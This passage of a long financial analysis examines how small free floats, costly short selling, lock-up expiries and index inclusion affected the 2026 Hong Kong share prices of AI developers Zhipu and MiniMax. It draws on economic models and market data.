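HSBC gave the last day of each lock-up, and cornerstones could sell the next day. Their six-month lock-up included the day of listing. MiniMax listed on 9 January, so its cornerstones were locked up through 8 July and could sell from 9 July. Zhipu listed on 8 January, so its cornerstones were locked up through 7 July and could sell from 8 July.

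The same difference will arise in January 2027. MiniMax says its directors' lock-up ends on Friday 8 January, so they can first sell on Monday 11 January. If Zhipu's one-year ban also includes the day of listing, it ends on 7 January, and the first holders can sell on Friday 8 January.

### Hong Kong's minimum float

Such small free floats were well within Hong Kong's listing rules, which set one minimum for shares in public hands and another for shares that holders are free to sell.

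The public float is the part of a company that insiders don't own. At MiniMax, it excluded the founders' vehicles and Alibaba but included venture funds that could not yet sell. The rules required the public to hold at least 10% of the Class A shares or HK$4.5 billion worth of them, whichever was more. At the offer price of HK$165, the HK$4.5 billion minimum was higher, at 12.2% of the Class A shares. Not counting either increase in the offer, MiniMax expected about 80% of its Class A shares to count as public, but only about 4% of the Class A shares could trade.

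The free-float minimum is the one that deals with lock-ups. Under Rule 8.08A, MiniMax could meet it by having HK$600 million of listed shares free of any restriction on sale at the time of listing. The same test for Zhipu gives these results at the offer prices, before over-allotment:

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Freely tradable shares | 11.7 million | 12.7 million |
| Value at the offer price | HK$1.36 billion | HK$2.10 billion |
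| Shares needed to reach HK$600 million | 5.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Those shares as a share of the company | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Both companies easily met the minimum free float, and each could have listed with a free float of only 1.2%. The minimum is a fixed sum of money, so it becomes a smaller percentage as a company's value rises.

A fixed minimum of HK$600 million of shares may be enough for ordinary trading whatever the size of the company, but it does not rise with demand. The Hong Kong public ordered HK$385 billion of shares in MiniMax's offer, and even 1% of that was more than six times the minimum.

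If 10% of all issued shares had been required to trade freely, both companies would have had to sell more shares or let some earlier shareholders sell from the first day, even with no cornerstone investors. Before over-allotment, Zhipu would have needed 44 million freely tradable shares but was selling only 37.4 million. MiniMax would have needed 30.9 million and was selling 29.2 million.

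## How a small float and costly short selling can hold a price up

An investor who thought Zhipu or MiniMax overpriced in the spring of 2026 could refuse to buy, but that does little to the price if enough other people want the few shares on sale. To push the price down, an investor who owns no shares has to sell short. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that a share becomes overpriced when investors disagree about its value and the sceptics cannot sell it short. The price then reflects the expectations of "only the most optimistic minority", as *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarised his argument.

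### A toy example

Suppose 100 investors value a share at evenly spaced amounts from HK$50 to HK$150, and each can hold at most one share. If only five shares are available, the five investors with the highest valuations buy them, and the price settles at about HK$145, roughly what the sixth-highest bidder would pay. If 50 shares are available, the price must fall to about HK$100 to attract 50 buyers. The investors' valuations are the same in both cases and average HK$100. With five shares available, most of the other investors could halve their valuations without changing the price.

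Short selling adds to the supply of shares. If the five owners lend out their shares and the borrowers sell them, buyers have to hold ten shares, and the price drops to about HK$140. If each new buyer could also lend out the share, and every sceptic could sell one short at no cost, the price would be about HK$98, close to the average opinion.

The jump from five shares to 50 ignores the fact that the shares released when a lock-up expires already have owners. Suppose the other 45 shares belong to locked-up holders outside the group of 100. If they all value the shares at HK$160, they keep them when the lock-up ends, and the price stays at HK$145. If they value them at HK$120, they sell about 25 and keep the rest, and the price falls to HK$120. If they value them at HK$160 but lend ten to short sellers, the price falls to about HK$135.

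Released shares therefore lower the price only if their holders value them below the market price or lend them to someone who does. A venture fund that has to return cash to its own investors has the same effect as a holder with a low valuation, whatever it thinks of the company.

### Paying for the chance to resell

Miller's argument covers a single moment. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) extends it over time, which gives a second reason for a high price. In the paper's model, two groups of investors trade a share that neither can sell short. Because shares are risky, each group will hold more of them only at a lower price. Both groups see the same two pieces of news, but each trusts a different one too much, so the more optimistic group can become the more pessimistic one as news arrives.

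Let Q be the free float, η each group's capacity to bear risk, and τ the precision of its forecasts. The discount that one group would demand for holding the whole float by itself is

K = Q ÷ (η × τ)

After the news, the price depends on how far apart the two forecasts are:

- If they differ by less than K, both groups hold shares, and price = average forecast − K/2.
- If they differ by more than K, the optimists hold everything, and price = optimists' forecast − K.

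When the gap exceeds K, the pessimists' forecast no longer affects the price, as in Miller's argument. A small float makes K small, so a mild disagreement is enough to leave the optimists as the only holders.

Someone buying before the news can foresee this. If the other group turns out to be much keener, the buyer can sell to it for more than the buyer then thinks the share is worth. This chance has a value of its own, which Hong and colleagues call the resale option. When both groups start with the same forecast, it is

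resale option = expected value of (gap − K), counting only the cases in which the gap exceeds K

The gap here is the other group's forecast minus the buyer's own. Buyers will therefore pay more than they think the company is worth, and can do so knowingly.

K rises in proportion to the float, so a larger float makes a profitable resale less likely and the profit smaller. If K starts at half the standard deviation of the gap, the option is worth 0.20 standard deviations. Multiplying the float by two and a half, as Zhipu's July expiry did, cuts this to 0.05. Multiplying it by seven, a low estimate of the increase at MiniMax, leaves almost nothing. The starting value of one half is arbitrary because nobody can observe K for a real share, but the option loses value quickly from most plausible starting points.

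As in Hong Kong, everyone in the model knows the expiry date in advance, yet the price can still fall on the day. Each group of outside investors believes that the insiders share its view of the company. The optimists therefore expect the insiders to keep many of their shares at the current price. But the insiders read the news correctly, so they are less optimistic and sell more than the optimists expected. If both groups start with the same forecast, the probability that the price falls on the expiry date is between 50% and 75%, depending on how closely the two pieces of news agree.

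Hong and colleagues illustrated the sizes involved with a hypothetical share resembling the internet companies of the late 1990s. They assumed that speculation made up 80% of its price before the lock-up expiry. In their preferred version, half of this speculative part came from differences in initial opinion and half from the resale option.

| Float after the expiry, compared with before | Change in price | Change in turnover | Change in volatility |
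|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −5% | −12% | −2% |
| 2 times | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| 2.5 times | −30% | −34% | −7% |
| 4 times | −76% | −55% | −14% |
| 5 times | −80% | −64% | −16% |

Turnover, the proportion of tradable shares that changes hands, falls because it takes a bigger change of opinion to move a larger float entirely from one group to the other. Volatility falls because the average of two opinions varies less than the higher of the two.

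The 2.5 row assumes the 80% figure and that insiders sell all their shares whatever the price, so it is not a forecast for Zhipu. The result also depends heavily on how the speculation is split between initial optimism and resale value. With the same increase in float, the price falls by 11% if the speculation is all initial optimism and by 45% if it is all resale value.

In the model, an expiry can lower the price even if the cost of short selling doesn't change, because optimists have more shares to absorb. An expiry can also lower the price by making shares easier for sceptics to borrow. Both effects can occur on the same day, so they are hard to tell apart afterwards.

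The art market offers a test because nobody can sell a painting short. When an artist dies young, fewer works will ever exist than collectors expected. *When a Master Dies* (Pénasse, Renneboog and Scheinkman, 2020) found that premature deaths permanently raised prices by 54.7% and resale volume by 63.2%. Supply and demand alone would predict the higher prices. The higher volume is better evidence for the speculative account, because a shortage by itself gives owners no obvious reason to trade more often.

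### Internet shares in 2000

The best-known evidence on company shares comes from the American internet boom. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, studied 400 internet companies whose shares had risen by more than 1,000% in about two years. In February 2000, short sellers had sold an average of 2.8% of these companies' issued shares, compared with 1.8% at other companies. Internet shares were also harder to borrow. A short seller leaves the cash from the sale with the lender, who pays less interest on it when the share is in demand among borrowers. The average rate was 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others.

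Ofek and Richardson also compared share prices with option prices. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell it at that price. Buying a call, selling a put and setting aside the cash to pay the set price gives nearly the same result as owning the share, so the package should cost about the same. If the share costs more, a trader can sell it short, buy the package and keep the difference. A persistent gap suggests that something is stopping short sellers. After trading costs, the share was too expensive relative to the package in 36% of the option pairs on internet companies, compared with 24% for other companies.

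Ofek and Richardson also found disagreement between types of investor. Institutions held a median of 26% of the shares in internet companies and 40% in other companies, so private investors, who may have been more easily carried away, had more influence on internet prices. After lock-ups ended, internet shares fell by as much as 33% relative to the index over six months. Ofek and Richardson linked the 2000 crash to the unusually large number of lock-ups that expired that year, which let less optimistic holders sell.

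Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, challenged this connection. Internet shares lost 58% of their value in five weeks of March and April 2000, and they collapsed whether or not their own lock-ups had expired. This weakens the claim that new supply brought down each company's price. Ofek and Richardson had allowed that falls among the companies with expiries might have shaken optimists' faith in all the others. This could be true, but almost any general crash would be consistent with it.

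The evidence on short selling is disputed too. In *Options and the Bubble*, Battalio and Schultz used intraday option prices from the peak of the boom and found almost no gap between the packages and the shares. Prices recorded even a few minutes apart can look inconsistent in a fast market, so their finer data deserve some weight. They also showed that ordinary investors could have bet against internet shares cheaply with options. Knowledge at Wharton's *You Could Have Shorted Dot Coms, You Just Didn't* describes work by Christopher Geczy, David Musto and Adam Reed suggesting that investors could have shorted dot-com shares but didn't.

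Tests across the wider market give conflicting results, perhaps because they measure different things. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports that shares on which analysts disagreed more later earned higher returns, the opposite of what Miller's argument implies. But Miller's argument requires both disagreement and an obstacle to short selling. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* found significant overvaluation in shares with both. Both conditions held for Zhipu and MiniMax in May 2026.

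### Betting against Zhipu and MiniMax

In mid-May the borrow cost, a short seller's annual fee as a percentage of the shares' value, was about 39% for MiniMax and 27% for Zhipu, according to figures from the data provider S3 Partners that Yu and Vishnoi reported. For an ordinary liquid share it was 0.25%. A short position opened on 14 May and held until the first day on which cornerstone investors could sell would have cost:

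| | Zhipu | MiniMax | Ordinary liquid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual borrow cost | 27% | 39% | 0.25% |
| Days held | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Cost over the period | 4.1% | 6.0% | 0.04% |
| Cost of a HK$1 million position | HK$41,000 | HK$60,000 | HK$380 |

These sums assume that the fee and the share price stay the same. They make the fee look like less of a deterrent than the annual rates do. An investor who expected MiniMax's share price to halve in July would have been willing to pay 6% to short it, so the fee alone can't explain why sceptics had so little effect on the price.

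The larger danger for short sellers was that the price would rise before the lock-ups expired in July. Zhipu reached HK$1,150 on 13 May and touched HK$1,993 on 29 May. Someone who had sold HK$1 million of shares short at the earlier price would have been down HK$733,000 on paper sixteen days later, with a broker demanding more cash. A short seller who was right that the price would fall in July could still have been forced to close the position in May. A lender can also ask for the shares back, and a short seller who can't borrow others then has to buy at the market price.

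EquiLend's *Knowledge Atlas Put Themselves on the AI Map* (2026), a note from a company that tracks securities lending, reports that Zhipu shares quickly became scarce to borrow. On 24 February borrowers were using 0.3% of the shares available for loan. Three trading days later they were using 70%, and from the start of April more than 90%. By late May only 290,000 of the 3.2 million shares in the lending pool were left. The whole pool was less than a fifth of Zhipu's free float, so the owners of most tradable shares were not offering them for loan. EquiLend put the borrowing cost at about 30% a year, close to S3's figure.

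High lending fees can also support a share's price by giving its owners income. An investor who can lend a share for 27% of its value each year may be willing to pay more for it. Hong and colleagues attribute this argument to Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen, in whose model a larger float lowers the fee and therefore the price. The effect on Zhipu was probably limited, since most owners were not lending their shares.

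Investors who can't borrow shares can sometimes use options to bet against them, but neither company had listed options or futures in May. Both had warrants, which are options issued by banks and traded on the exchange. From late April, banks including JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley issued at least 26 call warrants on each company, which pay off when the share rises, and very few put warrants, which pay off when it falls. Puts are expensive because a bank that issues one has to sell shares short, at 27% or 39% a year, and charge the buyer for it. A bank that issues a call can protect itself by buying some of the shares, which adds to demand.

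Battalio and Schultz objected that sceptics in 2000 had a cheap alternative in the options market, but in Hong Kong that alternative arrived only after the lock-ups had ended. A circular of 13 July from the exchange operator, HKEX (2026), lists MiniMax among 18 companies getting new options, with the earliest contracts expiring in August. Options on Zhipu were also trading by September. Because of volatility that month, HKEX let dealers in both companies' options quote buying and selling prices twice as far apart as usual, so betting through options was still not especially cheap.

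### How large the short positions were

Yu and Vishnoi reported from S&P Global's data that short positions were less than 4% of each company's issued shares. If the true figures were near 4%, they were well above normal for Hong Kong. The average for companies in the Hang Seng Index was 1.18% on 17 April, according to AASTOCKS's *S&P Global Market Intelligence Lists Top 10 HK Stocks* (2026).

Comparing a position with issued shares is misleading when most of those shares are locked up. Four per cent of Zhipu's issued shares is 17.8 million, slightly more than its free float of 17.4 million. Four per cent of MiniMax's is 12.5 million, or 73% of its free float. A position of "under 4%" could therefore be trivial or nearly as large as the free float.

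EquiLend's figures narrow the range for Zhipu. Investors had lent about 2.9 million shares to brokers, equal to 17% of the free float, and brokers had lent about 7.5 million to one another. Some of the loans between brokers were probably the same shares passed along. If none were, the total was 10.4 million, or 60% of the free float. Short sellers had substantially increased the number of shares buyers had to absorb, but the price had still multiplied.

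Daily short-selling figures count only new sales, so they can fall while the total outstanding stays the same. GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* (2026) reports that short sales of MiniMax fell from more than 900,000 shares on 24 April to under 200,000 on 28 April, with a similar pattern at Zhipu, and interprets this as a retreat by sceptics. At Zhipu, however, new sales may have fallen because borrowers were already using more than 90% of the available shares, which left few to borrow.

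The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's securities regulator, publishes weekly totals of short positions in the shares on a specified list. SFC's *截至16/01/2026指明股份合計須申報淡倉* (2026) shows that neither company was on the list a week after listing. Both had been added by the autumn. The totals include only positions that investors must report under SFC rules, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

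| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | not on the list | not on the list |
| Mid-May (S&P Global) | under 17.8 million shares | under 12.5 million shares |
| 30 October (SFC) | 10.6 million shares | 16.3 million shares |
| Value on 30 October | HK$5.13 billion | HK$2.63 billion |

The October row comes from the SFC's *Aggregated Reportable Short Positions of Specified Shares as of 30/10/2026* (2026). The short position in MiniMax was about 30% larger than the most it can have been in May. It was almost as large as the company's whole free float before July, and would have been very hard to build while the other shares were locked up. Over the next week it shrank by 9%, to 14.8 million shares, according to the SFC's *截至06/11/2026指明股份合計須申報淡倉* (2026).

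Zhipu's short positions in October were close in total to the upper estimate from EquiLend's May figures, so they may have changed little. But they had shrunk relative to the free float, to no more than a quarter of the 43.0 million shares tradable after the July expiry. The contrast with MiniMax is consistent with the sizes of the two lock-up releases, although short sellers may also have had other reasons to prefer MiniMax.

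### Two kinds of scarcity

A scarcity premium is the part of a share price that exists because there is little else to buy. Zhipu and MiniMax could have had one because few of their shares were tradable, or because few other developers of large language models were listed anywhere. Xiong Wei, a UBS analyst whom Lee cites, thought the lack of listed developers had raised the prices and the small floats had strengthened the effect.

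Commentary before July often conflated the two. Yu and Vishnoi open by suggesting that the scarcity premium might end in July with the lock-ups. They also quote HSBC's analysts, who wrote that share offerings by competitors would "reduce the scarcity premium" for companies like MiniMax. Three other Chinese developers, StepFun, Moonshot AI and Baichuan, were planning to list. The link between the premium and the lock-ups is Yu and Vishnoi's own, and the HSBC quote does not support it.

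Different events ease the shortage of tradable shares and the shortage of listed developers. A lock-up expiry makes more MiniMax shares available, while a listing by Moonshot would give investors another company to choose from. If the shortage of tradable shares held prices up, both stocks should have fallen around the expiries, and MiniMax should have fallen more because its release was larger. If the shortage of listed developers mattered more, both should have fallen as rivals listed, regardless of the lock-up dates.

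The two companies had similar free floats and the same shortage of listed rivals, yet by mid-May Zhipu's shares had risen by about 860% and MiniMax's by about 400%. Neither factor explains that difference, so investors must also have been responding to something about the businesses.

### The case that growth justified the prices

In mid-May Zhipu appears to have traded at slightly over 600 times its annual sales and MiniMax at about 410 times, compared with an average of 1.2 times for the Hang Seng Tech Index. Yu and Vishnoi give the higher ratio to MiniMax, but the companies' accounts suggest that they reversed the two. At 860% above its offer price, Zhipu was worth about HK$497 billion, or some 620 times its 2025 revenue, while MiniMax, at 400% above its offer price, was worth about HK$259 billion, or some 420 times.

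Because sales were growing so fast, optimists objected to using 2025 revenue at all and preferred annual recurring revenue, which projects the current rate of repeat sales over a year. GMT Eight puts this at US$150 million for MiniMax in February and US$250 million for Zhipu in March, each about double the company's 2025 revenue or more. On this basis, the mid-May prices fall to roughly 220 times sales for MiniMax and 255 times for Zhipu. The investment bank CICC had expected Zhipu's recurring revenue from selling access to its models to reach RMB1.7 billion, a sixtyfold rise in a year. Zhipu's shares were up 31.9% by midday when AASTOCKS reported this forecast alongside the company's results.

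There were reasons to expect the growth to continue. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that Chinese models delivered equivalent results at 15–20% of the running cost of American ones. Zhipu had doubled its prices since the start of the year, which is hard to reconcile with the price war that sceptics feared. GMT Eight reports forecasts that leading developers could reach US$2.5–5 billion of recurring revenue by the end of 2027. If the two companies reached that range, MiniMax's mid-May value would be 7 to 13 times sales and Zhipu's 13 to 25 times.

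New information about the businesses could also move the share prices sharply, even if the number of shares available to trade stayed the same. In mid-June JP Morgan raised its target price for Zhipu, and the shares closed 32.8% higher at HK$1,457, AASTOCKS reported. But the small float probably magnified that rise, because buying by a few investors moves the price more when few shares are available.

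Rapid growth and a small float can therefore both help explain the high price. The forecasts show why some investors were willing to pay so much, and Miller's argument explains how their opinion could set the price even if most others thought it absurd. The optimists may also have been right, because a price that depends on a small minority can still turn out to be too low.

Citi's valuation of MiniMax shows most clearly how much had to go right. Citi set a target of HK$1,330 a share by valuing the company at 30 times estimated 2028 sales, and it expected no profit until late 2029. At that target MiniMax would be worth about US$53 billion, which implies 2028 sales of nearly US$1.8 billion, more than 22 times the 2025 figure. The multiple of 30 is also a guess about what investors will pay for those sales when they may have many more listed developers to choose from. With a multiple of 15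 and the same sales, the target would have been HK$665, about a fifth below the price in mid-May.

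## Index funds, mainland buyers and price swings before July

Citi valued MiniMax by forecasting its sales, but index funds buy shares without judging their value. An index fund is meant to give its investors the return on a published list of shares, such as the Hang Seng Tech Index of 30 technology companies listed in Hong Kong, so it holds those shares in the same proportions as the index. When a company joins the index, the funds have to buy its shares around that day, whatever the price.

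### Why the price drops out

A company's proportion of the index is its weight. Compilers reduce the weight of a company with few tradable shares, because funds would otherwise have to chase shares that nobody can sell. HKEX's *Index Methodology*, the rulebook of a related index, gives the formula for the part of a company's value that counts:

counted value = share price × issued shares × free-float factor × cap factor

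Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The free-float factor is roughly the proportion of shares that can trade. The cap factor keeps any one company from dominating the index, and for a small member it is 1. A company's weight is its counted value divided by the total for all members, so the funds tracking the index buy

shares bought = fund assets × weight ÷ share price

= (fund assets ÷ total counted value) × issued shares × free-float factor

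The share price doesn't affect how many shares the funds buy. If Zhipu's price had doubled just before it joined, its weight would have roughly doubled too, and the funds would have bought the same number of shares for twice the money. The funds also hold about the same fraction of every uncapped company's free float, whether that float is 4% of the company or 90%.

### The entry on 8 June

On 22 May the compiler, Hang Seng Indexes Company, announced that Zhipu and MiniMax would join the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June. They replaced two software companies, Kingdee and Kingsoft, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three*. Zhang and Arcibal's *China AI firms Zhipu, MiniMax to join Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech* reports that investors had complained that the index was missing the AI boom. In October the compiler decided to expand the index to 50 companies, partly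 to reduce its reliance on internet giants, according to Yicai Global's *Hang Seng Tech Index to Add Almost 70% More Stocks*.

A company with a tiny free float can still qualify for an index. Hang Seng Indexes Company's *Index Methodology General Guide* (2022) includes a ranking by market value that ignores the float. Its trading test compares daily volume with the free float, so a company with few tradable shares can pass if those shares change hands often enough.

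The float mattered much more for the weights, which started at 0.53% for Zhipu and 0.36% for MiniMax, according to Wu in *Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone*. The share counts imply free-float factors of about 7.8% for Zhipu and 5.4% for MiniMax, before any rounding by the compiler. Zhipu's factor is twice its 3.9% free float because the compiler counts only its H shares. Zhipu and MiniMax were worth a combined HK$750 billion but took up less of the index than the companies they replaced, Kingdee and Kingsoft, which had weights of 0.70% and 0.67%.

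Morgan Stanley had forecast a far higher combined weight of 5–7%, and JPMorgan nearly 9%, according to Economic Information Daily's *智谱、Minimax双双纳入恒生科技指数* (2026). GMT Eight's *AI Leaders Zhipu and MiniMax Set to Reshape Hang Seng Tech* (2026) presented Morgan Stanley's figure as the weight on 8 June, but Wu describes it as one the companies could eventually reach. On Wu's reading the forecast was reasonable, because if the July releases multiplied Zhipu's counted float by 2.5 and MiniMax's by 12, their weights would rise to about 1.3% and 4.3% at unchanged prices.

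Yicai's *港股“AI双雄”剧烈震荡，解禁期大考在即* (2026) reported that Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, argued that the expiries would also attract buyers. But the next quarterly index changes would not start until 7 September, two months after the lock-ups ended, according to GMT Eight's *Hang Seng Index Company*.

### Mainland investors and MiniMax's delay

Stock Connect lets mainland Chinese investors buy eligible Hong Kong shares. A company with no mainland-listed shares usually qualifies by joining the Hang Seng Composite Index, which is much broader than the technology index. Zhipu became eligible on 8 June. MiniMax did not enter until 6 August, according to Liu (2026) in *入指入通”效应显现 港股AI资产迎来资金重估*.

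The founders' Class B shares caused the delay. Stock Connect has extra requirements for companies with unequal voting rights, including a trading history of six months plus 20 trading days. MiniMax completed six months of trading on 9 July, and the twentieth trading day after that was 6 August.

Zhipu therefore gained a new group of buyers a month before its lock-up expiry, and MiniMax four weeks after its own. Zhipu joined a second index, the HKEX Tech 100, in mid-June, according to National Business Daily's *港交所科技100指数半年度调整 AI龙头集中入列强化“硬科技”成色* (2026). MiniMax joined it on 13 August, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax将被纳入香港交易所科技100等指数* (2026).

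Some mainland money had arrived earlier through funds with permission to invest abroad. At the end of March, MiniMax was the largest holding of two such funds run by E Fund, and Zhipu was the second-largest holding of one run by GF Fund, according to Huanqiu's *港股AI企业受青睐!智谱、MiniMax获多只QDII重仓,产品业绩亮眼*. Both managers had been cornerstone investors, so some of these shares may have been under lock-up.

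### How much buying to expect

The highest forecast of the new demand was more than thirty times the lowest. The table compares the forecasts with the value of the free floats at closing prices on 5 June, the last trading day before the index change.

| HK$ billion | Zhipu | MiniMax | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the free float | 22.5 | 9.4 | 31.9 |
| Index funds, CICC | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Index funds, Morgan Stanley | | | 10–14 |
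| Index funds, JPMorgan | | | about 31 |
| Mainland investors, Bloomberg Intelligence | 51–92 | up to 47 | up to 139 |

Under JPMorgan's figure, index funds would have had to buy nearly every tradable share in both companies. CICC based its estimate on the actual weights and about US$52 billion of funds tracking the index. AASTOCKS's *CICC* reports that the estimated purchases amounted to roughly one day's normal trading in each share. Kingdee and Kingsoft faced much more disruption because the funds needed eight to ten days' worth of trading to sell out of them.

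*纳入恒生科指之前最后一个交易日，港股大模型双雄智谱、MiniMax遭遇重挫* (JRJ, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates for mainland investors and puts their total at more than HK$100 billion. The estimates add up to HK$98 billion with the low figure for Zhipu and HK$139 billion with the high one. The higher total is more than four times the combined free float.

Mainland investors often own 11–20% of large Hong Kong technology companies, according to India Infoline (2026), and the estimates probably apply that range to Zhipu. HK$51 billion and HK$92 billion are 11% and 20% of about HK$460 billion, which is close to what Zhipu was worth in mid-May. But 11% of Zhipu is 49 million shares, more than the 43.0 million that would be tradable after the July expiry. Unless Zhipu issued new shares, mainland investors could not reach even the low estimate before 2027. A 20% stake in MiniMax was possible only after July.

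GMT Eight describes a more modest pattern, with mainland holdings reaching about 9% of the free float within six months. At the 5 June prices, that would be HK$2.9 billion for the two companies. The article also gives scenarios of HK$370–880 billion, which must be a misprint because the upper figure exceeds the two companies' combined value at the time. Moving the decimal point one place gives HK$37–88 billion, which is closer to Bloomberg Intelligence's range.

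Even an impossible forecast of demand can raise a share price if traders buy in the hope of selling to the predicted buyers. On 22 May Zhipu rose 26.9% and MiniMax 15.9%. The index compiler published its announcement only after the market had closed, so investors were buying because they expected the companies to be added, not in response to the announcement, as Economic Information Daily describes it.

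### Prices from March to July

| Date | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | | 1,330 (high) | MiniMax's peak |
| 24 April | 935 | 777.50 | |
| 29 May | 1,993 (high); about 1,600 (close) | about 841 | |
| 5 June | 1,297 | about 552 | Last day before index entry |
| 8 June | 1,314 | 506 | Both join the index; Zhipu joins Stock Connect |
| 12 June | 1,097 | 396 | |
| 15 June | 1,457 | | JPMorgan raises its target for Zhipu |
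| 22 June | 2,980 (high); 2,410 (close) | | Zhipu's peak |
| 2 July | 1,754 | 356.80 | |
| 7 July | 1,610 | | Last day of Zhipu's cornerstone lock-up |

Prices are closing prices unless marked as highs, which are the highest prices within the day.

MiniMax's share price kept rising after the company announced that lock-ups on 25.8 million shares would end early, and it peaked five days later. By 2 July it had fallen 73% from that peak, back to its level on the second day of trading, as 李 noted.

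### Did the coming expiries cause the June falls?

Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that both companies' shares had fallen by about half in two weeks ahead of the expiries. This overstates Zhipu's fall, because it is measured from Zhipu's highest price on 29 May, while MiniMax's is measured from its closing price. Yicai's figures for the month imply that Zhipu closed at about HK$1,600 that day. Measured between closing prices, Zhipu fell by about 31% and MiniMax by 53%.

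That difference is the best evidence that the expiries were to blame, since MiniMax faced a far larger release. Its holders also seemed more likely to sell. According to a CICC analysis reported by Yicai, financial investors held more than a third of the MiniMax shares due for release, while the largest holder at Zhipu was a state-backed cornerstone investor. Venture funds usually want to sell eventually, whereas a state fund may be willing to wait.

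But MiniMax also launched its M3 model around 1 June, at a much higher price than its predecessor. Yicai reported that M3 was stronger but that opinion on it was sharply divided. Investors could reasonably worry that customers would refuse to pay and that MiniMax would have to cut the price. M3 and the lock-up expiry could each explain why MiniMax lost nearly a third of its value relative to Zhipu, and the share prices alone are not enough to separate their effects.

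On 31 May and 1 June, both companies also announced steps towards listings in Shanghai, which would create new shares and give mainland investors another way to buy. Zhipu planned to raise RMB15 billion, only about 2% of its market value, so the dilution was minor, and it may have mattered more that the shares would become less scarce.

Technology shares were also falling across Asia. On 8 June, South Korea's main index lost 8.3% and the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 2.7% after a strong American jobs report reduced hopes of interest-rate cuts. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 8.4% over the month to 12 June, according to Caixin. Caixin also mentioned a note by SPDB International, a Chinese investment bank, on money moving towards very large new listings; SpaceX went public on 12 June. Volatile shares tend to fall further than the market, but an 8.4% drop in the index leaves much of a 53% fall unexplained.

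The index change itself may have contributed. By the end of May, CICC estimated that index funds would buy about US$470 million of the two shares, compared with the US$4 billion JPMorgan had expected. Traders who had bought hoping to sell to those funds had a reason to sell early. On 5 June, when funds would normally have been buying, MiniMax fell by as much as 17% during the day and Zhipu by more than 10%.

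Zhipu's recovery is hard to reconcile with a general fear of the expiries. Its share price rose 2.7 times between its close on 12 June and its high on 22 June, even as the lock-up expiry approached. Zhipu had released its GLM-5.2 model, which ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on one global list of models for building web pages. JPMorgan raised its revenue forecasts for 2026–2030 by 7–16% and said it expected a profit in 2028, earlier than it had previously forecast, according to Chang and Feng in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*. Zhipu had also stopped offering the discounts it gave on earlier models, a sign that customers would pay more.

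A 16% increase in expected revenue does not by itself justify the share price more than doubling. New mainland buyers and the tiny free float probably magnified the response. Still, if investors had been selling Zhipu in early June mainly because more shares would become tradable in July, a better model gave them little reason to stop, since those shares would still become tradable.

The shares fell together again on 2 July, Zhipu by nearly 17% and MiniMax by nearly 15%. Some of the analysts 李 interviewed blamed the expiries. Others pointed to reports that Meta planned to sell spare computing power, which suggested a glut, or to investors moving back into Tencent and Alibaba. If the expiries had been the main cause that day, MiniMax should have fallen much further than Zhipu. Fear of new share supply therefore explains little of Zhipu's June fall, though it may partly explain the fall in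 MiniMax, which never recovered as Zhipu did.

### Buying Zhipu and shorting MiniMax

An investor who expected the July releases to hurt MiniMax's share price, but had no view on Chinese AI companies in general, could buy Zhipu shares and short the same value of MiniMax shares. If news moved both prices by the same percentage, the gain on one position would roughly offset the loss on the other, so the profit would depend on how MiniMax's shares did relative to Zhipu's.

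The lock-up schedule favoured this trade because MiniMax's July release of shares was much larger than Zhipu's. Mainland investors could also buy Zhipu before its release, but would not be able to buy MiniMax until August.

With HK$1 million on each side, the trade would have gone as follows, before fees:

| Period | Gain or loss on Zhipu | Gain on MiniMax short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 12 June | −HK$314,000 | +HK$529,000 | +HK$215,000 |
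| 12 June to 2 July | +HK$599,000 | +HK$99,000 | +HK$698,000 |

Each row is a new trade with HK$1 million on each side. In the first period the trade made money even though both shares fell. At May's rate of 39% a year, borrowing the MiniMax shares would have cost about HK$15,000 for the first period and HK$21,000 for the second.

These results make the idea look better than it is. Most of the second gain came from Zhipu's own rally, which had little to do with MiniMax's lock-ups. An investor who started at the close on 22 June would have lost 27% on Zhipu by 2 July and needed an equal fall in MiniMax to break even. The trade can also widen the gap it is meant to profit from, because it adds buyers of Zhipu and sellers of MiniMax.

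### Why the price did not adjust sooner

The lock-up dates had been public since the prospectuses, so in principle traders could have pushed MiniMax's price down months earlier. The fee for borrowing shares to short explains only a small part of the delay. At May's rate, even borrowing from the March peak to 9 July would have cost about 12%, too little to deter anyone who expected the price to halve.

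The greater problem for MiniMax's short sellers, as for Zhipu's in May, was keeping their positions open until July. Suppose someone correctly judged on MiniMax's first day that scarcity had helped push the price to HK$345, and sold HK$1 million of shares short. At the March peak the position would have shown a loss of about HK$2.9 million. On 2 July, after the price had fallen by almost three-quarters from that peak, the loss would still have been about HK$34,000, plus nearly six months of borrowing fees.

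Optimists who knew the expiry date could still expect the price to hold, because the effect of the expiry was uncertain. Analysts disagreed about the size of MiniMax's share release, and nobody could tell how many holders would sell. JPMorgan thought demand from index funds and Stock Connect would offset some of the selling.

The expiries also came at the start of a record wave of lock-up expiries in Hong Kong, according to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026). The article reported on 7 July that shares worth US$11.5 billion were about to reach the market and that some companies were considering sales of new shares. In January, investors could look up when MiniMax's cornerstones would be free to sell, but they could not know how many other companies would be competing for buyers' money that week.

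## The lock-up expiries of 8 and 9 July and the share sales that followed

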